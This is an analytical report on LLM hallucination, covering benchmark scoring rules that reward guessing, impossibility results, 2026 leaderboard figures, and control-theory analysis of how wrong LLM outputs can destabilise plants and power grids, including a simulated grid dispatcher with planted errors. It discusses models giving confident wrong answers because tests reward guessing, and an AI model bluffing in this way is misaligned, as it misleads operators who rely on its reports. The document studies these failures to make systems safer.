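Putting the tag list or the manual into the prompt can supply missing knowledge, but it doesn't prevent misreading. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor model, not a missing fact. The software splits the word into tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model doesn't receive individual letters. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models are prone to similar mistakes with tags such as FT-1021 and FT-1012.

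### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers refine the model through post-training, often partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine that goal. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than not guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

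They propose telling the model in the instructions that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. So answering pays only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
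|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues would prefer a penalty that reflects real harm, but they think this is impractical for a general benchmark because its users have very different things at stake. A plant can more easily match the penalty to its own risks. If a wrong torque value does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering should be 99%, and the engineers can write that into the test they use to choose an assistant.

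Stating a confidence threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. If a model is right only 80% of the time when it puts its confidence at 95%, it will answer many questions it should decline. To check for this, an evaluator would have to run the test at several thresholds and compare the error rates.

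I find the incentive argument convincing as far as it goes, but it is an argument about the best strategy for a test-taker.

Kalai and colleagues didn't train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some graders have since changed their rules. One legal benchmark listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion.

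### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that no LLM can ever be free of hallucination. The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. In a table of three models' answers to three yes-or-no questions, reversing the answers on the diagonal creates a "truth" that each model gets wrong at least once.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
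|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

The construction makes every model wrong on at least one question. It also works for an infinite list of models, including every stage of each model's training, and a variant makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. The result holds regardless of architecture, training data, prompts or temperature.

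The proof's weakness is that any computable function can serve as the truth. For each model, the function on which it fails is constructed to disagree with that model and needn't resemble anything an engineer would ask. A plant's tags and setpoints form a finite list, and a simple lookup table can get all of them right.

A model can fail on infinitely many possible questions and still fail rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would have infinitely many possible failures, but no operator would ever notice them.

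The other reply is that a model may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Because this system never hallucinates, they argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge such as a database. But their formal definition is stricter and counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, which, read literally, includes "I don't know".

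Declining to answer reduces a model's coverage. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) restates the dispute as a trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing an answer over a large range of questions. It claims no new theorem.

The results disagree less than their titles suggest, because they start from different assumptions:

| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
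|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, general bound | Error-free training text, good calibration, far more wrong answers than right ones | Errors at about twice the misclassification rate or more |
| Kalai and colleagues, facts without a pattern | Also that answers are random and independent, and that questions resemble the training data | Errors at about the singleton rate or more |
| Xu and colleagues | A computable model that must answer and learns only from examples, one correct output per input, any computable truth | For each model, some truth on which it errs infinitely often |
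| The database-and-calculator reply | The model may say "I don't know" | No hallucinations, but limited coverage |

The statistical bounds are more useful than the impossibility proof to someone choosing a system for a control room, because they show which questions are risky.

### Filling in what the data leave open

Models that reconstruct images or missing measurements make a similar kind of error, and here the cause is visible in the algebra. Suppose one meter at a substation measures the total load on two feeders (the lines that leave it) and reads 10 MW. The individual loads x₁ and x₂ satisfy

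x₁ + x₂ = 10.

If a meter reads 10 MW for two feeders combined, their loads could be 4 and 6 MW or 7 and 3 MW. Moving a megawatt from one feeder to the other doesn't change the reading. In general, if the measurements are y = Ax, adding any vector n with An = 0 to x leaves y unchanged. The set of all such vectors is the null space of A.

When a meter measures only the combined load on two feeders, its reading does not determine how the load is split, but a model trained on past data will still give a definite answer. If the meter reads 10 MW and feeder 1 has usually carried 40% of the load, the model returns 4 MW for feeder 1 and 6 MW for feeder 2. This split comes from the model's prior, which is what it learned about typical cases. On a day when a factory pushes feeder 1 to 7 MW, both estimates are wrong by 3 MW. Comparing them with the meter reading does not reveal the error, because they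 still add up to 10 MW.

The estimator in Bahi and Masrur's simulation gives a voltage for every bus, although only some buses have meters. It fills the gaps partly from loads predicted by a forecasting model, and its output doesn't show which voltages were metered and which were filled in. In a fast MRI scan, the scanner also skips some measurements, and a model fills in the missing detail based on typical anatomy. This can erase something unusual or add something that isn't there.

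Conventional estimation can't recover the missing information either. Engineers often fill the gap with typical loads, but they know which values are assumed and give them a low weight. Generating many reconstructions with a model could show how uncertain the split between the feeders is, because the split would vary while the total stayed the same. But that variation reflects only the training data, so if feeder 1 never carried 7 MW in the past, few of the reconstructions will show it doing so.

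### How small error rates compound

An agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. Over 100 steps it falls to 37%. To get through 50 steps with 99% reliability, an agent would need each step to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

Errors at different steps are often not independent, and how they are related affects how many runs are error-free. If an agent misreads kilowatts as megawatts at the start, every later calculation may contain the same mistake, so failures cluster in a few runs. With a 1% failure rate at each of 50 steps, the share of error-free runs can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 99%, if all steps fail together or not at all.

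If the 1% is the failure rate for a step when every earlier step was correct, the chance of a perfect 50-step run is exactly 0.99⁵⁰. Errors that propagate from the first mistake make a failed run worse, but they don't change this probability.

A wrong step also doesn't always ruin the outcome. A tool may reject a malformed request and let the agent try again, or the error may not affect a later stage. When Bahi and Masrur inserted hallucinations in their forecaster and estimator, only 3 of 257 episodes led to an unsafe action. Most of the unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher, the last agent before the equipment.

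### How often leading models hallucinate in 2026

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and engineering. Version 1.1 followed in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. The leaders at the start of November were:

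| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score (−100 to 100) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% therefore means that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 4% of the time, not that 4% of all its responses were wrong.

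The net score is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong, so we can work out the remaining figures. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, must have answered about 22% of all questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Gemini 4 Argon must have been right on less than half, because it missed the top three on net score.

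The net score is equivalent to the rule above with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above zero, while Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −130, although it might decline more often if the instructions mentioned the penalty. A hospital or a grid operator should probably prefer the model that answers fewer questions correctly but declines when it lacks the answer. Like Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 combined wide knowledge with frequent wrong answers in the spring, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

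Models answer more questions correctly than they used to. In March, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 56%, on the older and easier set of questions.

Abstention alone can change a model's ranking. In the software-package test in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini invented the highest share of the packages it mentioned, at 5.02%. But it also refused 31.51% of the prompts, so it had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, at 2.15%. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could pick the wrong model.

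In retrieval, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from their text rather than from memory. Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces hallucination, but point out that guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing useful. Vectara, a company that sells search software, tests the errors that remain when the model has the source text, and now uses a larger and harder set of documents. Subtracting Vectara's error rates from those of AA-Omniscience doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval, because the two tests use different tasks.

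Reasoning has mixed effects on hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on command-line sessions and found hallucination rates of 5.9–21.0% for reasoning models and 26.3–56.5% for standard ones. The comparison favors the reasoning models because they could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the standard ones could write only 256. On questions where the right response was to admit uncertainty, GPT-5.5 scored highest (84.3%) at its "high" reasoning setting, but it scored lower at the low, medium and extra-high settings than with no reasoning.

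*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, found the opposite ranking, with reasoning models hallucinating more. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but did much worse on the other kinds of prompt. A larger reasoning budget didn't raise the hallucination rate, so the extra reasoning text alone doesn't explain the result.

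These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a model use information it already has. In a command-line session, the answer is often in the log, so working through the log step by step is useful. If a technician asks for the service history of pump 7 at a site with six pumps, there is no history to work through.

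## How a wrong output becomes operational instability

A wrong number from an LLM often has little effect when it enters a controller. For example, the voltage may settle a percent too high and stay there until an operator notices. Occasionally, an error of about the same size makes the process unstable. The outcome depends less on the size of the error than on where it enters the control loop's equations.

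### Stability and input-to-state stability

A tank at its target temperature is in equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if a temperature that starts close to the target stays close to it. If the temperature also returns to the target, engineers call the equilibrium asymptotically stable.

These definitions describe a system after a single disturbance. On a power grid the disturbances never stop, because demand and wind change all the time. Input-to-state stability (ISS) is the version for that case. It requires that a bounded disturbance can push the system only a bounded distance from its target, and that the effect of the starting position fades. If x is the deviation from the target, the system is ISS when

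|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D)

for every starting point and every bounded disturbance. D is the largest disturbance so far. The function β shrinks to zero as time passes, and γ is zero when D is zero and rises with it. In a linear system, for example, β can be c·|x(0)|·e^(−λt) and γ can be c·D, with c and λ positive constants.

Sontag points out in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that the definition requires such functions to exist but does not limit their size. A grid could therefore be ISS and still burn out its customers' equipment if γ allows a 40% overvoltage.

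### Instability and three other failures

In an unstable loop, a disturbance grows or oscillates instead of dying out. Suppose a generator's voltage controller reacts too strongly. It corrects a small dip by raising the voltage too far, then corrects the rise by lowering the voltage even further, and each swing is bigger than the last.

A value can exceed its limit without continuing to grow. The unit error in Bahi and Masrur's simulation left seven buses above the voltage limit, but the voltages then stayed steady. However, their simulator calculates settled voltages for each 15-minute step, so it can't show a swing within a step.

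An unnecessary trip shuts down healthy equipment. If an assistant drafts a relay setting of 400 amps instead of 600, the relay will disconnect a healthy line when the evening load reaches 450. Customers can also lose service while every voltage on the network is normal. For example, a crew with the wrong feeder number on its work order can black out a village by opening one breaker.

One failure can lead to another, because a growing oscillation usually ends in a trip, and a trip can overload the line next to it. But the failures need different remedies, and retuning the controller would not help the village.

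### The LLM's error as a disturbance

In the supervising role, a fast controller keeps using the parameters θ from the LLM's last answer until the next one arrives. Du and Chan split that answer into the ideal value and an error,

θ = θ* + δ,

and assume that large errors are rare,

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ p(ε),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the error. If θ is a voltage setpoint and p(100 volts) is 0.001, at most one answer in a thousand misses the best value by more than 100 volts.

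This condition is weaker than it looks. At one call a minute, the controller receives 1,440 answers a day, so it could get one or two of these large errors every day. The condition at 100 volts also does not limit how large they are. Misplaced decimal points would cause errors of this kind.

The other defects of an LLM have close counterparts in networked control, the study of control loops that run over unreliable communication links. An answer that takes eight seconds acts like a delayed signal because it is based on readings eight seconds old. A call that times out acts like a lost packet. LLMs also write numbers in tokens, so a setpoint may come out as 11.0 kilovolts when 11.04 would have been best. Engineers call this kind of rounding quantization and already have methods for handling it. Hallucination fits less well, because a receiver can detect a missing packet, but a false setpoint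 arrives on time and in the right format. Du and Chan therefore treat hallucination as a disturbance rather than a lost packet.

Their stability condition has two parts:

- With ideal parameters, the ordinary loop is ISS with respect to disturbances in the controller's output.
- The LLM's error is bounded in probability, as above.

If both hold, the whole system should be stable in a practical or statistical sense, ending up within some distance of its target. That distance grows with the error bound and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each method needs its own assumptions and proof.

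They also concede that the second part is generally unavailable. An LLM can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so nobody can infer its true error rate from its output probabilities. They found almost no stability analyses of this type for systems with an LLM in the loop, and no benchmark that tests whether the loop stays stable when the LLM makes errors.

### A worked example

Take a chemical reaction that heats itself. The hotter it runs, the faster it goes, so without control a deviation x from the target temperature grows at the rate dx/dt = x. A controller cools it in proportion to the deviation, with u = −kx, where k is the gain. Together they give

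dx/dt = (1 − k)x,

with time in seconds. (A real reactor would be slower.)

With k = 3 the deviation dies out. Now add a disturbance d that never exceeds 0.1 in size, so that dx/dt = −2x + d. Whenever x is more than 0.05 from zero, the cooling term is stronger than the disturbance and pushes x back. In full,

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|·e^(−2t) + 0.05,

which has the form of the ISS bound. In the long run x stays within 0.05 of its target.

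Suppose the LLM misplaces the decimal point and sends k = 0.3. The equation becomes dx/dt = 0.7x + d. Even if the disturbance stops, x doubles every ln 2/0.7 ≈ 0.99 seconds and, starting from 0.05, passes 1 after about 4.3 seconds. The table gives results for some gains in between.

| Gain k | How far x can stray in the long run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | No limit: x can drift by 0.1 every second |
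| 0.3 | No limit: x doubles about every second |

A wrong target behaves differently. Leave the gain at 3, but let the LLM send a target of r when the right one is 0. The controller now applies u = −3(x − r), so

dx/dt = −2x + 3r + d,

and x settles within 0.05 of 1.5r. (It overshoots r because this simple controller has no term that removes a steady offset.) A target of 0.1 puts x near 0.15. If a decimal slip turns the 0.1 into 1, x goes to about 1.5, which is ten times worse and might well wreck the reactor, but it stops there. The target error adds a constant push to the equation, while the gain error changes the number that multiplies x, and if that number becomes positive the loop feeds its own deviation.

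The same difference breaks a step in Du and Chan's argument. To turn an error in the parameters into a disturbance of the controller's output, they use

‖Δu‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖,

where Δu is the change in the output and L is a fixed constant. For the target this works with L = 3. For the gain, the slip from 3 to 0.3 changes the output by 2.7x, which is 0.135 when x is 0.05 and 27 when x is 10. The parameter error is the same 2.7 both times, so no fixed L will do.

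The survey states that the inequality requires the controller's response to its parameters to be Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes faster than some fixed rate. But the survey also lists gains among the parameters an LLM may set. For a gain, the condition holds only if something else already keeps x within a fixed range, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The concern is also practical, since the survey cites research in which LLMs adjust the gains of PID controllers, the standard industrial type, for truck platoons.

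Sontag explains that systems in which the input multiplies the state are generally not ISS, even when they are stable with zero input. They can still have a weaker property, studied by Chaillet, Angeli and Ito (2014) in *Combining iISS and ISS With Respect to Small Inputs*, of staying bounded while the disturbance is below a threshold, though they may diverge above it. The reactor has this property. It tolerates any gain error that keeps k safely above 1, so the threshold for the error is just below 2. A guarantee for gains would therefore need a hard lower limit on k. It isn't enough for low values to be improbable, but a simple range check would be sufficient.

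How long the error lasts also matters. At k = 0.3, a deviation grows about fourfold in two seconds, and the loop reverses that growth in 0.7 seconds once the gain is back at 3. A minute at k = 0.3 would multiply the deviation by more than 10^18. A real reactor would not reach that point, because the cooling valve would be fully open or the shutdown system would have acted long before.

The example is a deliberately hard case because the plant is unstable without its controller, whereas many industrial processes settle on their own. If the uncontrolled equation were dx/dt = −x, a gain of 0.3 would only make the loop sluggish.

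### Wrong setpoints, modes and limits

A wrong setpoint is the best-documented way for a wrong output to cause instability, although it has been documented only in simulation. The error in Bahi and Masrur's network was of this type because it was in the dispatcher's message. It resulted in a limit violation, as the reactor example suggests.

Sontag describes a robot arm with a standard tracking controller that follows any constant target. But certain moving targets, even within fixed bounds, set off a resonance that makes the arm's motion grow without limit. So an LLM that repeatedly revises a target could in principle destabilise a machine even if each value is acceptable.

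An AI agent that retunes a controller or switches between several can also make a system unstable, even if each mode is stable on its own (Eslami and Yu, 2026, *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*). In many stable systems, the state moves away from equilibrium before it returns. If the agent switches modes at the end of each outward swing, the next mode starts another outward swing, and the state keeps moving away instead of returning.

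The cure is to stay in each mode long enough. Let r be the rate at which a mode shrinks an energy-like measure of the deviation, and ν the largest factor by which that measure can jump at a switch. The average time between switches, τ, is long enough if

τ > ln ν/(r − bT),

where T is the total delay and b is the price in decay rate for each second of it. With ν = 3, r = 0.5 per second and no delay, 2.2 seconds are enough. If delay uses up half of r, the figure doubles to 4.4 seconds. Continuous retuning draws on the same margin.

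Eslami and Yu tested this on a simulated system with two stable modes. Without delay, the formula required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulation became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. The formula is cautious by design, so switching faster than it allows doesn't necessarily make a system unstable. They set language errors to zero, so the result isolates the effect of timing. An agent that always picks the mode that looks best at that moment can destabilise a loop without hallucinating.

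They recommend a band in which the agent may not switch. For example, if the agent's score for choosing between two modes has to move from −0.2 to 0.2 before the mode changes, and the score moves by at most 0.1 per second, switches are at least four seconds apart. The band does not prevent a single switch into the wrong mode, such as a start-up mode on a running turbine. The controller then stays in that mode until a person or another system overrides it.

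A wrong limit changes when other equipment acts but doesn't itself move the process. A limit that is too tight causes an unnecessary trip, like the one with the 400-amp relay, and one that is too loose makes the protection act late or not at all when a fault occurs. This route is inferred from how protection works, and neither Du and Chan nor Bahi and Masrur measured it for an LLM.

### Wrong pictures of the plant and its network

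An LLM can also do damage without sending a command, by misreporting the current state to a controller or an operator. A constant error in the report has an effect like that of a wrong target. In the reactor with k = 3, a temperature reading 0.1 too high leaves the true temperature about 0.15 too low.

Old readings are more dangerous than slightly wrong ones. If the controller acts on values that are τ seconds old, the loop becomes

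dx/dt = x(t) − 3x(t − τ),

and it is stable only while τ is below about 0.44 seconds. Beyond that the controller keeps cooling after the reactor has already become too cold, and the swings grow. Nothing else is wrong in this case, because the gain is right and each reading was true when the sensor took it. A decimal slip upwards makes the loop still less tolerant. At k = 30 it can stand a delay of only 0.05 seconds.

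This applies when the stale values feed the fast loop itself. In most designs the fast controller has its own sensor, and the LLM's account reaches only the supervisor or the operator. The simulation evidence is fairly reassuring, because the errors Bahi and Masrur planted in the forecaster and estimator rarely led to an unsafe action. However, their detector missed stale messages more often than any other type.

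A false map of the network is a special case. An assistant that believes a tie switch between two feeders is open may plan for two separate feeders when there is really one. Du and Chan's model goes further and lets the LLM rewrite the network of controllers, by setting how strongly each one responds to its neighbours. Take two units that should share a load equally. Each moves towards the other at a rate a, so the difference D between them follows

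dD/dt = −2aD.

With a = 0.5, the difference shrinks to 37% of its size every second. If the LLM leaves the link out, a = 0 and the difference never shrinks. If it gets the sign wrong, a = −0.5 and the difference grows. A program can easily reject a negative number, but a missing link looks like an ordinary design choice, since most pairs of units in a large network have no link.

Du and Chan warn that decisions can make sense locally but contradict each other across the network. They cite many systems in which LLMs coordinate robots, vehicles or traffic signals, and report that almost none comes with a proof that the whole group stays stable. So far, the argument for this route to instability is theoretical, with no measured case to support it.

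### Late advice and time scales

Advice can become wrong while the model is writing it or an operator is reviewing it. Suppose an assistant detects low voltage at a substation and recommends raising the transformer tap. The answer takes twenty seconds and the operator's approval another three minutes. By then the automatic tap changer has raised the voltage, and the recommended step pushes it too high. If the assistant then recommends a step down, equally late, it and the tap changer can keep overcorrecting each other.

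Eslami and Yu add the time for sensing, reasoning, tool calls and switching into a total delay, which reduces the margin in their formula. An agent that consults five tools before it answers may therefore give better advice but make the loop less stable.

Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the controlled system changes. In the ten seconds an LLM might need to notice and correct the bad gain, the reactor's deviation would grow about a thousandfold, so only something faster than the LLM could save the reactor. A greenhouse warms and cools over many minutes, and Du and Chan cite a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, controlled the climate of one containing live plants. An LLM would be far too slow to do the job of a generator's voltage regulator.

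In slow plants, though, an LLM can switch modes too often. If the time scale of Eslami and Yu's simulated system is stretched by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time between switches rises from 1.3 seconds to almost 22 minutes. An LLM that reconsiders its choice every minute can easily switch sooner than that. Unless something stops it from acting on every answer, calling the model more often is therefore riskier, even though it sounds safer.

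### Agents that react to each other

In a one-way chain, each agent passes its output to the next. If every stage is input-to-state stable (ISS), so is the whole chain, which Sontag gives as one of the main reasons the concept is useful. A wrong forecast can still do harm at the end of the chain, possibly a lot, but its effect can't grow without limit.

A ring of agents has no such protection. Suppose one agent forecasts demand from the charging schedule and another sets the schedule from the forecast. If the first passes on half of any error it receives and the second multiplies errors by 1.5, each round leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the error, and about 6% remains after ten rounds. If the second multiplies errors by 2.5 instead, the error grows by 25% each round and is about nine times the original after ten. The error shrinks when the product of the two multipliers, or gains, is below one,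 which control theorists call a small-gain condition. Sontag's version covers nonlinear systems, where the gains are functions and the condition is more complicated.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure these gains for an LLM, which may respond to a small change in its prompt with no change at all or with a completely different plan. Eslami and Yu note that no single agent can in general check the stability condition, because the delay may occur in one agent and the switching in another. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor, but their proofs cover only one agent.

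Du and Chan predict contagion, in which one hallucinating agent spreads its error through a network before anyone detects it. The closest measurement, by Bahi and Masrur, shows errors passing down a one-way chain within each time step. Each action also changes the grid conditions that the agents see 15 minutes later, but Bahi and Masrur did not report any error that grew from one time step to the next.

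### The same error at many sites

In a hypothetical grid, separate companies run 500 batteries of 1 megawatt each and all use the same model, which has a 1% chance of getting a given battery's schedule wrong on any evening. If the errors are independent, about 5 megawatts are scheduled wrongly on an average evening, and rarely more than 12. But if the model makes the same error at every site at once, all 500 megawatts are scheduled wrongly on about one evening in 100, and none on the rest.

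The average is the same whether the batteries trip at different times or together, but the grid can absorb scattered trips and perhaps not simultaneous ones. Operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of their largest single unit, and no single battery here would count as large. The error might also look minor at each site, since one tripped battery is a nuisance to its owner, but 500 trips in the same minute could lower the frequency of a small grid.

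A vendor's update that reaches every customer overnight, or an ambiguous sentence in a manual that all the sites put into the prompt, could cause copies of a model to make the same error at many sites. Low sampling temperatures increase this risk by making the copies' answers more alike. Differences in local data reduce it, because sites with their own tag names and load curves send the model different prompts, and some of those sites will avoid the error.

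A check that Bahi and Masrur ran at a single site provides the best available evidence that models share errors. They trained five forecasters on the same data and flagged a claim when it disagreed with the group. This worked better than any other method on errors planted in the forecasts, since the group didn't share those errors. But the check caught only 19.4% of the load errors that the forecaster made by itself. The five models tended to be wrong in the same places even though they had been trained separately.

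Those were small conventional networks on one simulated feeder, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often two refineries with the same LLM would fail together. Du and Chan likewise argue that one hallucinated configuration can misdirect many loops at once, but they don't measure how often this happens. The feeder result is still a good reason not to use a second copy of a model to check the first.

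## Power grids

Grid companies forecast demand, estimate the state of the network, dispatch power stations and batteries, switch lines in and out, plan maintenance outages and respond to alarms. A generative model used for any of these tasks could give a wrong output. The examples below are invented.

| Task | Wrong output | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The evening peak comes out 10% too low | The operator starts too few power stations and has to buy reserves at short notice |
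| State estimation | A bus at 1.06 p.u. appears as 1.02 | Nobody lowers a voltage that is too high |
| Dispatch | A battery gets an order to charge at 0.2 MW instead of 2 MW | Surplus wind power pushes the voltage up |
| Switching | The plan opens breaker 12 instead of 21 | The wrong customers lose supply, or a crew starts work on a live line |
| Outage planning | The assistant misses that two lines due for maintenance back each other up | One more fault overloads whatever is left |
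| Advice during alarms | The assistant blames a failed line when only a data link has failed | The operator redispatches power stations for no reason |

Dispatch and switching are the grid tasks most exposed to false or misleading model outputs, because an order can change the grid within minutes. Researchers are already testing LLMs on both. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) prompts the model to act as a grid operator and solve a dispatch problem. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to recommend switching actions in a fixed format, so that software can verify them before anyone carries them out.

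### A rural feeder run by three agents

Bahi and Masrur simulated the effects of such errors when nothing checks them. Their feeder is a 20,000-volt rural network with 97 monitored buses. Its loads peak at 10.6 MW, while the wind and solar plants under the dispatcher's control can produce 45.7 MW. Surplus power flows back towards the substation and raises the voltage along the way. Without any control, at least one bus is outside the band of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. in 31% of the 15-minute steps in a year, and the voltage reaches 1.080 p.u.

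Only 16 of the buses have voltage meters. The forecaster and the estimator supply the missing information, and at each step the dispatcher writes a message of 14 numbers. Twelve are orders that set the battery power and curtailment percentage for each of six zones. The other two are the expected highest voltage on the feeder and the expected total power curtailed. The dispatcher learned to write these messages by imitating an "expert", a conventional optimisation program with access to the true state of the grid.

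### One error, from message to voltage

The power that a zone pushes into the network is roughly

p = (1 − κ)R − L − b,

where R is the available wind and solar power, κ the share of it that the dispatcher curtails, L the load and b the power going into the batteries. Take a windy hour with R = 8 MW and L = 1 MW. The right order is to curtail 25% and charge at 2 MW, which leaves 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 MW to export. Suppose this puts the zone's highest bus at 1.045 p.u., just inside the limit.

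Now the dispatcher writes 0200 kilowatts instead of 2000. The message still has the right format, and 200 kW is well within the battery's limits, so the software accepts it. The zone exports 4.8 MW. If each extra megawatt raises the voltage at that bus by 0.01 p.u., the voltage there rises to 1.063 p.u. The meters report the high voltage correctly, but the dispatcher doesn't write another message for 15 minutes.

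Those numbers are made up, but the worst case in Bahi and Masrur's runs came from the same type of scale error. It caused a voltage of 1.067 p.u., or 21,340 volts, which is above the limit of 21,000. Bahi and Masrur don't say whether a battery order or a curtailment order contained the error, and either could have produced that voltage.

With no control, the feeder reaches 1.080 on its worst day, compared with 1.067 under the worst hallucination. The hallucination therefore undid only part of the dispatcher's work.

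### Errors that nobody planted

The first part of the experiment covered 52 test days without planted errors, and the estimator stayed within tolerance throughout. The dispatcher sent a hallucinated message in 19 of the 4,992 steps (0.38%), and 18 of these messages misreported only the total curtailment.

The remaining one was an unsafe action that would have left a voltage outside the band, although the expert had a safe alternative. It did no harm because, in this part of the experiment, the simulated grid followed the expert's orders and the agents' messages were only recorded for scoring. One unsafe order in 52 days is about seven a year, but a single event is statistically compatible with true rates from about one every five years to nearly 40 a year.

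### Errors injected on purpose

In the second part, the dispatcher's orders did control the simulated grid, and nothing checked them before they reached the equipment. Bahi and Masrur ran the same 16 test days three times and planted about 126 error episodes in each run, roughly one every three hours. The table compares the average of the three runs with the expert's results on the same days.

| | Unprotected agents | Expert |
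|---|---|---|
| Bus-steps outside the voltage band | 0.07% | 0% |
| Hallucinated actions carried out | 37.7 | 0 |
| Zone-steps with battery charge beyond its limits | 34.7 | 0 |
| Renewable energy curtailed | 30.1 MWh | 30.0 MWh |
| Operating cost | €45,000 | €42,600 |

A bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step. A run has about 149,000 of them, so 0.07% is around 100 bus-steps. The standard deviation of battery violations across runs, 42.2, is larger than their average, which suggests that one bad run produced most of them.

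Bahi and Masrur chose the number of errors, so these figures show how much damage a given number does, but not how often a real feeder would leave its band. If they had not set the number, the dispatcher would have produced about six hallucinated messages in 16 days, nearly all of them harmless misstatements.

The roughly 120 error episodes planted in the dispatcher caused most of the unsafe actions, while only 3 of the 257 planted upstream led to one. Bahi and Masrur didn't test why, but two features of the design may explain the difference. The dispatcher receives only the highest estimated voltage in each zone, so a false value at any other bus often doesn't reach it. It also imitates an expert that aims to stay 0.004 p.u. inside the limits, which leaves room for small errors. An operator who reads the estimated voltages directly wouldn't have either protection.

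These percentages should not be applied to a real control room. The dispatcher has 0.83 million parameters and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, so it can't misread a manual or invent a substation. The injected errors are synthetic, and a commercial LLM may fail in other ways. The simulation can't show a growing oscillation, so its results provide no evidence about instability. In a real control room, too, the last agent before the equipment probably deserves the most checking.

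### LLMs that do the calculation themselves

Tests of full-size LLMs mostly measure whether the model's answers are correct, without connecting the model to a simulated grid. The basic calculation, called power flow, uses the loads and the lines to find the voltage at every bus and the power that the main generator has to supply. One textbook method, Gauss-Seidel, starts from guessed voltages, corrects each one using the voltages at neighbouring buses, and repeats until the corrections are tiny.

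Chen, Huang and Sun (2026), in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, asked three LLMs to compute power flow for a network of only three buses, with no calculator or code. They used 50 random cases and four styles of prompt. The best combination was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain textbook-style question. It came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of cases and within 1%, the accuracy the researchers would want from a solver, in 10% of cases. It was off by more than 20% in 22% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% in 38% of cases with every prompt style, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model included as a baseline, almost never came that close.

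(The paper also reports average errors of less than 1 MW for the two better models. That can't be right if a fifth or more of the answers miss by over 20% on a network that carries hundreds of megawatts. The figures would make sense in units of 100 MW.)

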